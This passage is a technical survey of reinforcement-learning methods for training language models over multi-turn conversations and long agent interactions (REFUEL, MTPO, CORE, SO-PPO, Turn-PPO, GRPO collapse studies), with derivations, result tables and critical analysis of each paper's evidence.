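$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,y)\big] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t).$$

This is the penalised objective from earlier, with the current policy as the reference model and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. Its solution therefore has the familiar form

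$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_t(y\mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,y)}.$$

Nobody can compute $Z(s)$, which sums over every possible reply, but it is the same for two replies $y$ and $y'$ to the same transcript. Solving the formula for $Q$ for each reply and subtracting removes it:

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\Big] = Q(s,y) - Q(s,y').$$

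The right-hand side is still unknown, but the rewards of the two finished conversations, $r$ and $r'$, are unbiased estimates of the two $Q$ values. REFUEL therefore fits the new policy by least squares, minimising the average of

$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid s)}{\pi_t(y\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi(y'\mid s)}{\pi_t(y'\mid s)}\Big] - (r - r')\Big)^2.$$

Least squares predicts the average of noisy targets, so luck in single conversations cancels out given enough data. Suppose asking the watering question earns a reward of 0.9 when the user answers, which happens 80% of the time, and 0.1 when the user gives up. Guessing always earns 0.5. The reward difference is then +0.4 in 80% of pairs and −0.4 in the rest, an average of +0.24. At $\eta = 5$, the update multiplies the odds of asking rather than guessing by $e^{5 \times 0.24}$, or about 3.3.

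REFUEL needs no critic, but every training example takes two complete conversations. It also comes with a guarantee. If the regression has an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$, then after $T$ iterations at least one of the policies falls short of a comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most the order of

$$H\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}} + H\sqrt{C_s\,C_y\,\varepsilon}.$$

Here $C_s$ is the largest factor by which $\pi^*$ reaches some transcript more often than the training policies do, and $C_y$ is the corresponding factor for replies. If $\pi^*$ asks a clarifying question half the time and the current policy does so once in a thousand replies, $C_y$ is at least 500. If the current policy never asks, the guarantee no longer applies. REFUEL can reinforce a good conversational strategy only if the model already tries it sometimes.

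### What each change contributed

The policy in the main experiment was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model. Conversations began with prompts from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, and ran for up to five turns, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 simulating the user. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with the starting model's on 500 test prompts, once for each turn.

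Gao and colleagues compared REFUEL with versions of RLOO, DPO and REBEL, a single-turn method whose regression loss REFUEL extends. They left out PPO because its critic would have needed too much memory. The results therefore show faults in training on the last turn and on stored conversations, but are not evidence for or against PPO.

The table gives win rates averaged over the five turns. "Any" means that training picked a turn at random and scored the conversation after continuing it to the end.

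| Earlier turns | Replies trained on | Turn trained | RLOO | DPO | REBEL loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | Stored | Last | 46.4% | 45.8% | 46.7% |
| Stored | Policy's own | Last | 44.3% | 51.6% | 51.5% |
| Policy's own | Policy's own | Last | 48.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Stored | Policy's own | Any | 50.2% | 52.7% | 54.2% |
| Policy's own | Policy's own | Any | – | – | 56.6% (REFUEL) |

After last-turn RLOO on stored data, the model lost to its starting point more often than it won, whereas REFUEL won 56.6% of comparisons. This ten-point gap has several causes. RLOO's gradient is unbiased only for replies that the policy itself wrote, so training on stored replies puts it at a disadvantage. The REBEL column gives a fairer comparison because the loss stays the same. Training on the policy's own replies added 4.8 points, having the policy hold the earlier conversation itself added 2.7,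 and training at any turn rather than only the last added 2.4.

Conversation length confounds the middle step. When the earlier turns came from the dataset and the policy wrote the replies, 54% of the training examples had one turn and about 3% had five. When the policy held the conversations, each length made up about 20%. Some of the benefit attributed to removing covariate shift may therefore come from more training on long conversations. The benefit of training at any turn is easier to interpret because the conversation lengths match in that comparison. With earlier turns from the dataset, this benefit was 5.9 points for RLOO, 1.1 for DPO and 2.7 for REBEL.

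Gao and colleagues write that methods in which the policy generates the earlier turns itself consistently beat those that use stored turns. Their own RLOO results are an exception: training at any turn on stored conversations gave a win rate of 50.2%, compared with 48.0% for last-turn training on the policy's own conversations. The differences of two or three points between one method and the next could also be due to chance, since a win rate on 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points, but the full ten-point difference is too large for chance to explain.

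The advantage grew as conversations went on. REFUEL's win rate rose from 55.2% at the first turn to 58.6% at the fifth, while the win rate of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which was not trained with REFUEL, fell from 70.4% to 55.4%. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with REFUEL had apparently caught up with the larger model by the fourth turn.

### When the user's messages are fixed in advance

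A second set of experiments took the user's messages from the dataset in their original order, regardless of the policy's replies, instead of generating them with a model. Every method did well on Anthropic's dialogues, with win rates between 74.5% and 82.8%, but two failed badly on UltraInteract.

| Method on UltraInteract | Win rate | Reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, stored turns, last turn | 67.2% | 0.88 | 119.6 |
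| RLOO, stored turns, any turn | 33.3% | −0.27 | 87.5 |
| REBEL, stored turns, last turn | 70.4% | 0.93 | 121.7 |
| REBEL, stored turns, any turn | 34.4% | −0.25 | 61.3 |
| REFUEL | 79.6% | 0.87 | 93.2 |

Gao and colleagues do not explain the collapse, but their results rule out some causes. Reward fell along with the win rate, so this is not over-optimisation. Two algorithms failed almost identically, so the fault is unlikely to lie in RLOO. Training at any turn can't be harmful in itself, because it gave RLOO its best result on Anthropic's dialogues.

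User messages in UltraInteract, unlike those in Anthropic's data, often criticise the stored reply in detail. When the policy writes a different reply, the criticism no longer fits. In one printed example, the user complains that the assistant counted three hours from noon to 1 pm, although the policy's reply had correctly counted one. A policy trained at an early turn would then be rewarded or penalised for how well it later responds to complaints about an answer it never gave.

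The mismatched messages can't fully explain the failures, because REFUEL trained on the same messages and had the best win rate. Last-turn training also worked, even though it used stored turns as the failed runs did. The failures came either from combining stored earlier turns with mismatched later ones or from a fault in the code that affected both runs, and the published results don't show which.

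### Preferences between whole conversations

REFUEL takes its reward from a model that gives each conversation a score. Shani and colleagues at Google instead ask which of two complete conversations is better. To test this, they built Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student without being told how the student learns best, for instance through discussion. Gemini wrote the initial conversations, and two T5 models, small by current standards, learned from them to play the teacher and the student. Gemini also judged which conversations were better, following instructions that favoured clear, enthusiastic teaching and active participation.

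Their algorithm, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), trains the policy to win such comparisons against itself. With $\mu$ as the reference model and $\alpha$ as the strength of the KL penalty, the update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid s) \propto \mu(y\mid s)^{\alpha\eta}\;\pi_t(y\mid s)^{1-\alpha\eta}\;e^{\eta Q(s,y)}.$$

Here $Q(s,y)$ is the chance that the finished conversation beats one held by the current policy, minus the KL penalties still to come. The update resembles REFUEL's but adds a term that pulls the policy back towards $\mu$. In a simplified setting without neural networks, Shani and colleagues prove that it converges to a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats on average once the penalty is included. Comparing conversations directly also allows for circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single score per conversation can represent.

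The practical version has a critic and estimates advantages with GAE, as PPO does, but its loss has no clipping. The critic makes one prediction per turn.

The main baseline, single-turn RLHF, learned from comparisons between two replies at one point in a conversation. The judge was told to consider the replies' effect on the whole conversation. Multi-turn RLHF used a reward model trained on complete conversations. The table gives the win rate of the method named first, as judged by Gemini on 1,000 conversations per comparison. The MTPO figures are for its better variant, which mixes the policy with the reference model during self-play.

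| Comparison | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn RLHF against supervised model | 79.4% | 70.5% |
| Multi-turn RLHF against supervised model | 83.6% | 89.9% |
| Multi-turn against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

The 95.1% may be an error for 93.1%, since the paper gives the losing side 6.9%. The third row best tests whether training on whole conversations helps, because both methods learn a reward model and differ mainly in what the model scores. The benefit was slight for the smaller model and large for the bigger one.

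Results over three seeds were less consistent with a second judge, Flan-T5 XL. Multi-turn RLHF again beat single-turn RLHF in direct comparisons, winning 60.1% of the time. But single-turn RLHF beat the supervised model more often than multi-turn RLHF did, in 83.6% of comparisons versus 78.8%.

Shani and colleagues also tried a single-turn method that accounts for what raters can't foresee. For each pair of replies, they continued both conversations to the end and used the preference between the completed conversations. This version did no better than the single-turn baseline, winning 48.5% of their comparisons, and multi-turn RLHF beat it 59.2% of the time. If raters' lack of foresight were the main problem, the change should have closed most of that gap. The researchers suspect that the preferences go out of date, because the continuations show what the old policy would have done next and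 training changes that policy. REFUEL generates fresh continuations at each iteration, which should reduce the problem.

In another test, the policy played a car dealer and the reward was the sale price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 when it was trained only on which of two conversations had earned more. With models learned from stored preference data, MTPO reached 58.6 and multi-turn RLHF 53.2. These figures, all with 95% confidence intervals of 0.3 or less, indicate that comparisons can carry nearly as much information as prices. The test had no single-turn baseline, so it does not show whether training over several turns helps a dealer, who may gain by opening with a price that looks too high.

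### Two ways to give PPO a reward over several turns

Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, keep PPO unchanged and handle the multi-turn problem entirely in the reward model. They study an assistant at Meta that suggests messages for a business to send to its customers. The reward is 1 if the customer says they intend to do something the business wants, such as make a purchase, and 0 otherwise.

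The method takes logged conversations and labels each suggestion with its discounted return,

$$G_i = \sum_{j\ge 0}\gamma^j\, r_{i+j+1}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, the suggestion just before a sale gets a return of 1 and the one four messages earlier gets 0.81. A network learns to estimate $Q$ by predicting this return from the transcript and the suggestion. Ordinary single-turn PPO then uses the estimate as its reward model. The new policy goes live, produces new logs, and the cycle repeats. A clarifying question that tends to precede sales would score well even though it doesn't close a sale by itself.

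The justification is a standard result about policy improvement. If $V^\pi$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the start of the conversation, then

$$V^{\pi'} - V^{\pi} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[Q^\pi(s,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q^\pi(s,y)]\Big].$$

If the new policy $\pi'$ does at least as well as the old one at every transcript, as measured by the old policy's $Q$, it does at least as well over the whole conversation. Covariate shift still matters because the overall improvement is an average of the gains at each transcript, taken over transcripts that the new policy produces, while PPO trains on transcripts from the old one.

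The guarantee is also sensitive to errors in the estimate of $Q$. If the estimate is wrong by up to $\epsilon_Q$, the value can fall by as much as $2\epsilon_Q/(1-\gamma)$, even with perfect optimisation. For $\gamma = 0.95$ and an error of 0.01, that is a fall of 0.4, in a problem where the total reward never exceeds 1. The limit on the error has to hold for whatever replies PPO finds, and learned rewards tend to be least accurate on those replies. Jiang and colleagues recognise that the estimate will be reliable only near messages the old policy tried, and propose collecting more varied messages by prompting the model to change its tone or length.

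This approach needs no simulated user. It can't use REFUEL's paired continuations, because a real customer can't have the same conversation twice. The paper is a proposal without experimental results, and tests on live traffic were still under way when it appeared in November 2025.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs*, take the opposite route and give PPO a reward at every turn. Their subject is persona drift, in which an assistant gradually loses track of what a user has told it. A vegetarian who mentions a friend's steak dinner has not changed diet, but a model may update its picture of the user anyway. Their system, CORE, keeps an explicit record of preferences. At each turn it decides whether new evidence should change the record, wait for confirmation or be disregarded, and then answers or asks for clarification. The reward is

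$$R_t = 0.35\,R^{\text{act}}_t + 0.30\,R^{\text{state}}_t + 0.25\,R^{\text{ans}}_t + 0.10\,R^{\text{clar}}_t,$$

where the terms score the decision about the record, the accuracy of the record, the quality of the reply and the use of clarifying questions. If each term runs from 0 to 1, a charming reply that wrongly rewrites the record forfeits up to 0.65. The last term also penalises needless questions, since always asking would be an easy way to seem careful.

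The PPO settings were ordinary, with a clipping range of 0.2, a KL coefficient of 0.05, $\lambda = 0.95$ and four passes over each batch. The table gives alignment scores out of 100, as judged by GPT-5.1, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. RLPA is the strongest competing method.

| Method | ALOE | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.2 | 49.4 |
| DPO | 64.3 | 51.3 |
| RLPA | 75.8 | 65.1 |
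| CORE | 82.9 | 76.5 |

On a stress test with ambiguous remarks and social pressure, CORE preserved the user's established preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 71.9% for RLPA. It is unclear how much of this difference is due to PPO, because CORE also had a supervised stage with detailed labels for each decision, and the main ablations remove parts of the system without comparing it before and after PPO. Removing the reward for revising the record lowered the ALOE score by 3.4 points, and removing the calibration reward lowered it by 2.3. These rewards helped, but most of the lead over plain supervised fine-tuning probably came from elsewhere.

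### Simulated users and model judges

REFUEL and MTPO depend on a model that plays the other side of the conversation. REFUEL prompted its simulated user with the dialogue so far and an instruction to write the question it would ask next. The simulated user therefore always asks a question, and has no natural way to answer one from the assistant, give a missing detail or show impatience. The experiment could hardly measure the benefit of clarifying questions, even though an assistant's failure to ask them is one of the problems that motivate the method.

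A simulated user may also let mistakes pass. One conversation printed to illustrate REFUEL's strengths concerns the smallest number of square tiles needed for a floor measuring 8 m 47 cm by 7 m 77 cm. The policy wrongly converts 7 m 77 cm to 877 cm and arrives at 933 tiles. The user never objects, and uses the remaining turns to ask about ever larger tiles. The largest tile that fits without cutting is 7 cm wide, which gives 13,431 tiles. None of the five models shown found that answer. The same simulated user did challenge another model's answer of nine tiles, so it can notice errors, but not dependably.

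REFUEL was tested with the same simulated user it was trained with, so some of its lead over methods trained on stored conversations may come from familiarity with that simulator's behaviour. A test with a different simulator could have checked this. The risk is greater when the simulator has a narrow range of behaviour. *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) uses a frozen simulator whose prompt lists changing one's mind and being vague as rare behaviours, though real customers do both.

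One remedy is to train the simulator itself. *MIMESIS* (2026) does this, then freezes the simulator while the policy learns with GRPO. *DIAL* (2025) treats a realistic simulator as essential for both training and evaluation. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* explains that realism matters because the simulator's errors also accumulate quadratically with the length of the conversation. It therefore fits the simulator to human conversations before training the policy. Replacing stored dialogues with simulated ones removes a mismatch in the assistant's turns but may introduce one in the user's.

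Some tasks need neither an improvising user nor a judge. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL with Verifiable Accuracy* (2025) splits a problem into pieces and reveals one per turn. The policy writes all its own replies, so it trains on the kind of transcript that occurs in use, and the reward depends on a checkable answer. Some conversations never reveal a necessary piece, and the correct response is to abstain. This training teaches a model to wait for information, but it works only where an answer can be checked.

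For open conversation, the evidence still comes from model judges. GPT-4 judged all the comparisons behind REFUEL's win rates. In Education Dialogue, Gemini both supplied the training preferences and judged the main results, so a high win rate shows that the policy learned Gemini's preferences, which Shani and colleagues say was their goal. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.1, against people on 720 replies and found agreement of 0.78, close to the 0.81 between people. Human evaluators also preferred CORE to RLPA in 62 of 96 pairs of conversations, and RLPA to CORE in 22. But that study didn't compare last-turn training with training on whole conversations, and the two studies that did used no human users or judges.

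## Token-level PPO in long interactions

Training on whole conversations makes each episode much longer, so a reward that arrives at the end has to be used to train thousands of earlier tokens. Most of the evidence on how PPO handles this comes from agents that look up facts, shop online or solve puzzles. Software can check whether these agents succeeded, so there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. A collapse in these experiments therefore points to a fault in the optimisation, whereas in the Fudan run the reward model also contributed.

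### How a final reward fades

The direct weight that GAE gives the final reward in a token's advantage falls exponentially with the token's distance from the end:

| Distance from the end (tokens) | $\lambda = 0.95$ | $\lambda = 0.99$ | $\lambda = 0.999$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 3,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 5% |

A conversation with five replies of 200 tokens already has 1,000 tokens, without counting the user's messages.

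The rest of the weight goes to the critic's predictions at later tokens, so the fading does no harm if those predictions are accurate. But the critic usually learns from the same faded signal. Without KL terms and with $\gamma = 1$, its training target at token $t$ is

$$\hat V_t = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t-1}\lambda^{n-1}\,V(s_{t+n}) + \lambda^{T-t-1}R,$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens, counted from zero, and $R$ is the final reward. The sum is a weighted average of the critic's own later predictions, which at $\lambda = 0.95$ lie about 20 tokens ahead on average. Suppose the critic starts out predicting the same value everywhere. Even if it fits its targets perfectly each time, it needs about 50 rounds of training before the final reward has much effect on its predictions 1,000 tokens earlier. At $\lambda = 1$ the target is simply $R$, and one round is enough. Real networks generalise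 between positions, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

### A critic that favours early tokens

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied this problem at ByteDance in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to solve problems from AIME, an American maths competition, by writing out long chains of reasoning. The task has only one turn, but the replies are as long as many conversations. Under ordinary PPO, replies became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell. The reward depended only on the final answer, so it did not favour shorter replies.

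The team traced the problem to the common practice of initialising the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score finished replies and tends to give unfinished ones lower scores. As a critic, its predictions therefore rise as the reply gets longer, and GAE credits each rise to the last token.

Suppose the predictions rise by 0.001 per token. At $\lambda = 0.95$, this adds 0.02 to the advantage of a token far from the end, but only 0.008 to that of a token ten places from it. Early tokens therefore look better purely because of their position. Yuan and colleagues do not explain how this shortens replies. One plausible explanation is that PPO software often subtracts the batch's average advantage, which would make many late advantages negative and discourage tokens that occur only in long replies.

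Before PPO started, they trained the critic on replies from a fixed policy until its predictions settled, and this stopped the collapse in length. They also set $\lambda$ to 1 for the critic's targets while keeping a lower value for the policy's advantages. The table shows how often the model solved an AIME problem in one attempt, with replies and prompts limited to about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | $\lambda$ for the policy | Problems solved |
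|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| PPO with both changes | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| PPO with both changes | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| PPO with both changes | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| PPO with a pretrained critic | 1 | 29.4% |
| GRPO | – | 35.8% |

The critic clearly mattered, but the experiment does not measure how much harm the fading reward did. The paper's version without separate values of $\lambda$ has the same AIME score as the run that used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks, and is probably the same run. The paper does not seem to test a pretrained critic that was then trained with $\lambda = 0.95$.

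The drop at $\lambda = 1$ contrasts with the Cohere experiments on short dialogue replies, where PPO's reward rose with every increase in $\lambda$ up to 1. Over thousands of tokens, the extra noise apparently outweighs the reduction in bias, at least for the policy.

### A search agent that collapsed after 250 steps

Reward fading cannot explain every collapse. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling*, set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1, and token-level PPO still failed. (They called their remedy ST-PPO in the first version of the paper, from November 2025. The later version calls the framework SORL and its form of PPO SO-PPO.)

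The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model that answered factual questions using a search tool. It wrote its reasoning and a query between special tags, received three passages from Wikipedia, and could search again before answering. Each conversation had at most three turns.

Between about steps 250 and 300, the advantages became erratic and the share of valid tool calls collapsed. The gradient then exploded and the success rate fell. Shortly before this, importance ratios had begun to vary widely on the tokens that mark the output format. These tokens contain no reasoning, but a search query with a broken tag never reaches the search tool.

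An unreliable critic combined with unstable importance ratios fits the measurements better than reward hacking does, although the paper describes the erratic advantages and invalid actions as typical of reward hacking. A policy that had learned to exploit the reward would have kept scoring well, but success fell. One failed run isn't enough to show which problem came first.

PPO's clipping doesn't prevent such spikes, because it doesn't limit the gradient when a token with a negative advantage has become more probable. At a probability ratio of 5, such a token contributes five times as much to the gradient as it would at a ratio of 1.

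### One importance ratio per turn

The first part of the remedy replaces the separate token ratios with their geometric mean over a turn. For turn $k$, with $n_k$ tokens, transcript $s_k$ and reply $y^k$, the ratio is

$$w_k = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y^k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^k\mid s_k)}\right)^{1/n_k} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t\in k}\log\rho_t\Big).$$

If one token in a 50-token turn has a ratio of 5 and the others have a ratio of 1, the turn's ratio is only $5^{1/50}$, or about 1.03.

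The change also alters how PPO assigns credit. Differentiating the exponential gives

$$\nabla w_k = \frac{w_k}{n_k}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^k\mid s_k).$$

PPO multiplies $w_k$ by each token's advantage and adds up the results, leaving out the tokens where clipping removes the gradient. Before averaging over the whole conversation, turn $k$ therefore contributes

$$w_k\,\Big(\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{t\in k,\ \text{unclipped}}A_t\Big)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^k\mid s_k).$$

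Every token in the turn now gets the same credit, the sum of the unclipped advantages divided by the length of the turn. A single bad estimate from the critic matters less, but the policy can no longer learn that one sentence in a turn was better than another.

Clipping the geometric mean also allows large changes in the probability of a whole turn. With the usual upper limit of 1.2, a 50-token turn can become about 9,100 times more probable ($1.2^{50}$) before its ratio reaches the limit.

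In a single run, the new ratio prevented the enormous gradients seen with token-level PPO. But the gradient norm still sometimes jumped to between 1,000 and 2,000, and the success rate dropped sharply when it did.

### Smaller steps when many tokens hit the limit

The second part of the remedy reduces the size of those updates. Let $g_{\text{all}}$ be the gradient that PPO would compute without clipping, and $C$ the part of it that comes from clipped tokens. The actual gradient is then

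$$g_{\text{PPO}} = g_{\text{all}} - C.$$

Li and Elmahdy's team call $C$ the clipping bias. In token-level PPO its size grew during training, along with the gradient's. A large $C$ indicates that many tokens in the batch have moved far from the policy that wrote them, so SO-PPO takes a smaller step:

$$g_{\text{SO-PPO}} = \frac{g_{\text{turn}}}{\max(\|C_{\text{turn}}\|,\,1)}.$$

Here $g_{\text{turn}}$ is the gradient with turn-level ratios, and $C_{\text{turn}}$ is the corresponding clipping bias. If $C_{\text{turn}}$ has a norm of 4, the gradient shrinks to a quarter of its size. The lower limit of 1 ensures that the correction never enlarges the gradient. The method scales down the gradient for the whole batch but doesn't restore what clipping removed.

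On two question-answering datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, token-level PPO reached a good success rate and then collapsed, while SO-PPO kept improving. These success rates are averages over three trials. Splitting each batch into four updates instead of two, which makes the later updates more off-policy, made ordinary PPO less stable, but SO-PPO still did not collapse.

The team also trained on medical multiple-choice questions. SO-PPO averaged 53.9% across medical benchmarks, ahead of ordinary PPO with search, and a GRPO version with the same step-size rule averaged 55.3%. Both scores come from step 150, earlier than the collapse in the failed search run, so they are better evidence of performance than of stability.

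Experiments with GRPO on Natural Questions help separate the effects of the remedy's two parts, ratio averaging and the step-size rule. Ordinary GRPO collapsed, and so did GSPO, a variant that uses a length-averaged ratio for the whole reply. GRPO with the step-size rule stayed stable, even though it kept token-level ratios.

### PPO and GRPO in shopping and puzzle tasks

The *Turn-PPO* study from Amazon and the University of Texas gives a more favourable picture of PPO. Li and colleagues trained agents on two tasks. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop for a described product, chooses its size and colour, and buys it. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes onto target squares, and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The table gives the average reward, which is scaled differently in each task.

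| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B, no long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3 1.7B, long reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5 7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Token-level PPO trained without crashing in all five settings, while GRPO crashed in three. The researchers tried to stop GRPO from crashing by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the KL term, and using more varied questions in each batch. The last change delayed the crash, and the other two did not help. Even without a crash, Qwen3's reward did not improve during PPO training when long reasoning was switched on.

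Turn-PPO's critic makes one prediction per turn, after reading the latest message from the environment, so the steps in GAE are turns instead of tokens. The best settings were about $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$. In a five-turn interaction, the final reward's direct weight in the first turn's advantage is still $(0.99 \times 0.9)^4$, or 63%. If the same settings were applied to each token, that weight would be almost zero. Li and colleagues write that both parameters must be 1 in token-level PPO because training otherwise diverges, but they publish no measurements of this. Turn-PPO may outperform token-level PPO partly because it can use a lower $\lambda$.

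Turn-PPO and SO-PPO limit updates differently. Turn-PPO's main formula multiplies the token ratios together, while SO-PPO takes their geometric mean. If each of 50 tokens becomes 1% more probable, Turn-PPO's ratio is 1.64, which exceeds the clipping limit, and SO-PPO's is 1.01. As a result, Turn-PPO clipped far more of its data than token-level PPO did. Its developers credit the clipping with smoother training, but SO-PPO's developers treat heavy clipping as a warning. Both methods hold back the policy when a batch has become unreliable, Turn-PPO by dropping turns and SO-PPO by shrinking the step.

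### How GRPO makes correct replies less likely

GRPO's crashes have a more specific explanation in search tasks. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that four Qwen2.5 models of 3 and 7 billion parameters all collapsed within 300 training steps. The researchers tracked the probability that the policy gave to correct replies, which training should raise. In one run, this probability barely changed at first, although the reward rose. It declined slowly from about step 60, then fell sharply after step 120 while the gradient grew.

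Part of the cause is that every turn gets the same advantage, which penalises a good search query when a wrong answer follows it. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong replies began with a search that found the same documents as the search in a correct reply.

This overlap alone explains the early stagnation better than the later fall. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so if all the correct replies and 60% of the wrong ones began with the same query, and the wrong ones had equal advantages, 40% of the positive push on the query would remain. A fall requires an additional cause. Deng and colleagues prove that wrong replies do more damage when the policy gives them a low probability and represents them internally much like correct ones. Lower probabilities then lead to larger harmful updates, which lower the probabilities further.

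For each question, they also started from the same saved model, applied one GRPO step and measured how the probability of the correct replies changed. Late in training, this probability fell for more than half of the questions. This test gives stronger evidence than two curves that move together, because it measures the effect of an update directly.

Their fix penalises updates that lower the total probability of a turn from a reply that was at least average. Training collapsed at step 200 without the penalty and at about step 220 with a penalty weight of 0.01, but continued past step 500 with a weight of 0.2. For the 7-billion-parameter base model, the average score on seven question-answering benchmarks rose from 35.0% at GRPO's best checkpoint before collapse to 48.0% with the penalty.

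### Why PPO looks stable in some studies

Deng and colleagues describe PPO as comparatively stable in search tasks, but Elmahdy's team saw it collapse on the same kind of task with the same base model. In a third study, *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents on four small environments with up to five turns, and PPO's results varied by task.

| Study | Task and policy size | Token-level PPO |
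|---|---|---|
| SO-PPO | Search, 7 billion | Collapsed at steps 250–300 |
| *Turn-PPO* | WebShop, 1.7 and 3 billion | No collapse in 200 steps |
| *Turn-PPO* | Sokoban, 3 billion | No collapse in 200 steps |
| *Turn-PPO* | Sokoban, 7 billion | No collapse in 100 steps |
| *RAGEN* | Sokoban, 0.5 billion | Gradient spikes at step 110 |
| *RAGEN* | Frozen Lake, 0.5 billion | Reward collapsed at step 90 |
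| *RAGEN* | WebShop, 3 billion | No collapse |

Part of the disagreement is over wording, since PPO can be steadier than GRPO and still fail eventually. In *RAGEN*, PPO collapsed later than GRPO on Sokoban and on a simple gambling task. GRPO was steadier on Frozen Lake, where the agent sometimes slips in a random direction, perhaps because the randomness makes rewards hard for PPO's critic to predict.

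The only 7-billion-parameter run in the *Turn-PPO* study stopped at step 100, long before the step at which the search agent of that size failed, so it is not evidence that PPO would have remained stable in a longer run.

Training length can't explain the Sokoban results, however, because the 0.5-billion-parameter model failed in less time than the 3-billion-parameter model trained without failing. The *Turn-PPO* code builds on *RAGEN*'s, but the experiments differ in model size and in the number of puzzle attempts per step, which is 512 in *Turn-PPO* and 128 in *RAGEN*. Either difference could explain the results, because a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and a larger model starts with more of the necessary skill.

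The number of updates per batch is a weaker explanation. More updates made PPO less stable in the search experiments, but the search agent collapsed with two updates per batch, while the *Turn-PPO* agents did not collapse with four. The task itself is another possible explanation. Retrieved passages are long and unlike the model's own writing, and Deng and colleagues found that replies became less probable with each additional search. No study has run the same long experiment on both kinds of task, so the task's role is still a guess.

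### Repetition, hesitation and mismatched context

*RAGEN* attributes its agents' eventual fall in reward to repetition. Early in training, the agents reasoned about each situation in varied ways, but later they reused a few fixed phrases whatever the situation. Wang and colleagues call this the Echo Trap. It resembles the pattern collapse of the Fudan model, except that the reward falls, because the environment doesn't overrate the repeated pattern.

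Several measurements changed before the reward did. In the Frozen Lake run with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same puzzle dropped at step 40, and the average reward collapsed at step 90. But a narrower spread can also mean that the agent has learned the task. If success earns 1 and failure 0, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 at a 50% success rate to 0.22 at 95%. Performance on Frozen Lake was close to its best when the spread dropped.

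Experiments with filtering provide better evidence. The team kept only the puzzles on which the agent's results varied most. Keeping 75% of the data postponed the collapse on Frozen Lake from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it. But filtering leaves less data and so fewer updates, which might delay a collapse by itself. The Echo Trap is also not specific to long interactions, because both algorithms collapsed on the gambling task, which has only one turn.

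Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *T²PO*, blame poor exploration instead. After inspecting failed runs, they concluded that agents "hesitate", meaning that they keep reasoning after it has stopped being useful or repeat turns that make no progress. Their method computes an uncertainty score from the probabilities of the possible next tokens. When the score stops changing, the method ends the reasoning and makes the agent act. If a turn's average score is almost the same as the previous turn's, the method discards the turn and samples another.

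T²PO improved stability and performance on WebShop, household tasks and search. These results only indirectly support the claim that hesitation caused the collapse, because cutting off long reasoning also removes many noisy tokens from the gradient, which could help on its own. The rule for turns can also fail when an agent makes steady progress. An agent that confidently opens the right product page and then confidently selects the right size may have nearly the same score both times, although both steps were useful.

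These accounts describe different symptoms, so there may be several kinds of collapse. Before collapse, the agents in *RAGEN* became repetitive, while the agents trained by Deng and colleagues became less certain of every token, though the length of their replies changed little. The success of a repair is weak evidence of the cause, because filtering, penalties on falling probabilities and smaller steps all restrain the policy, and each could delay a collapse that began for another reason.

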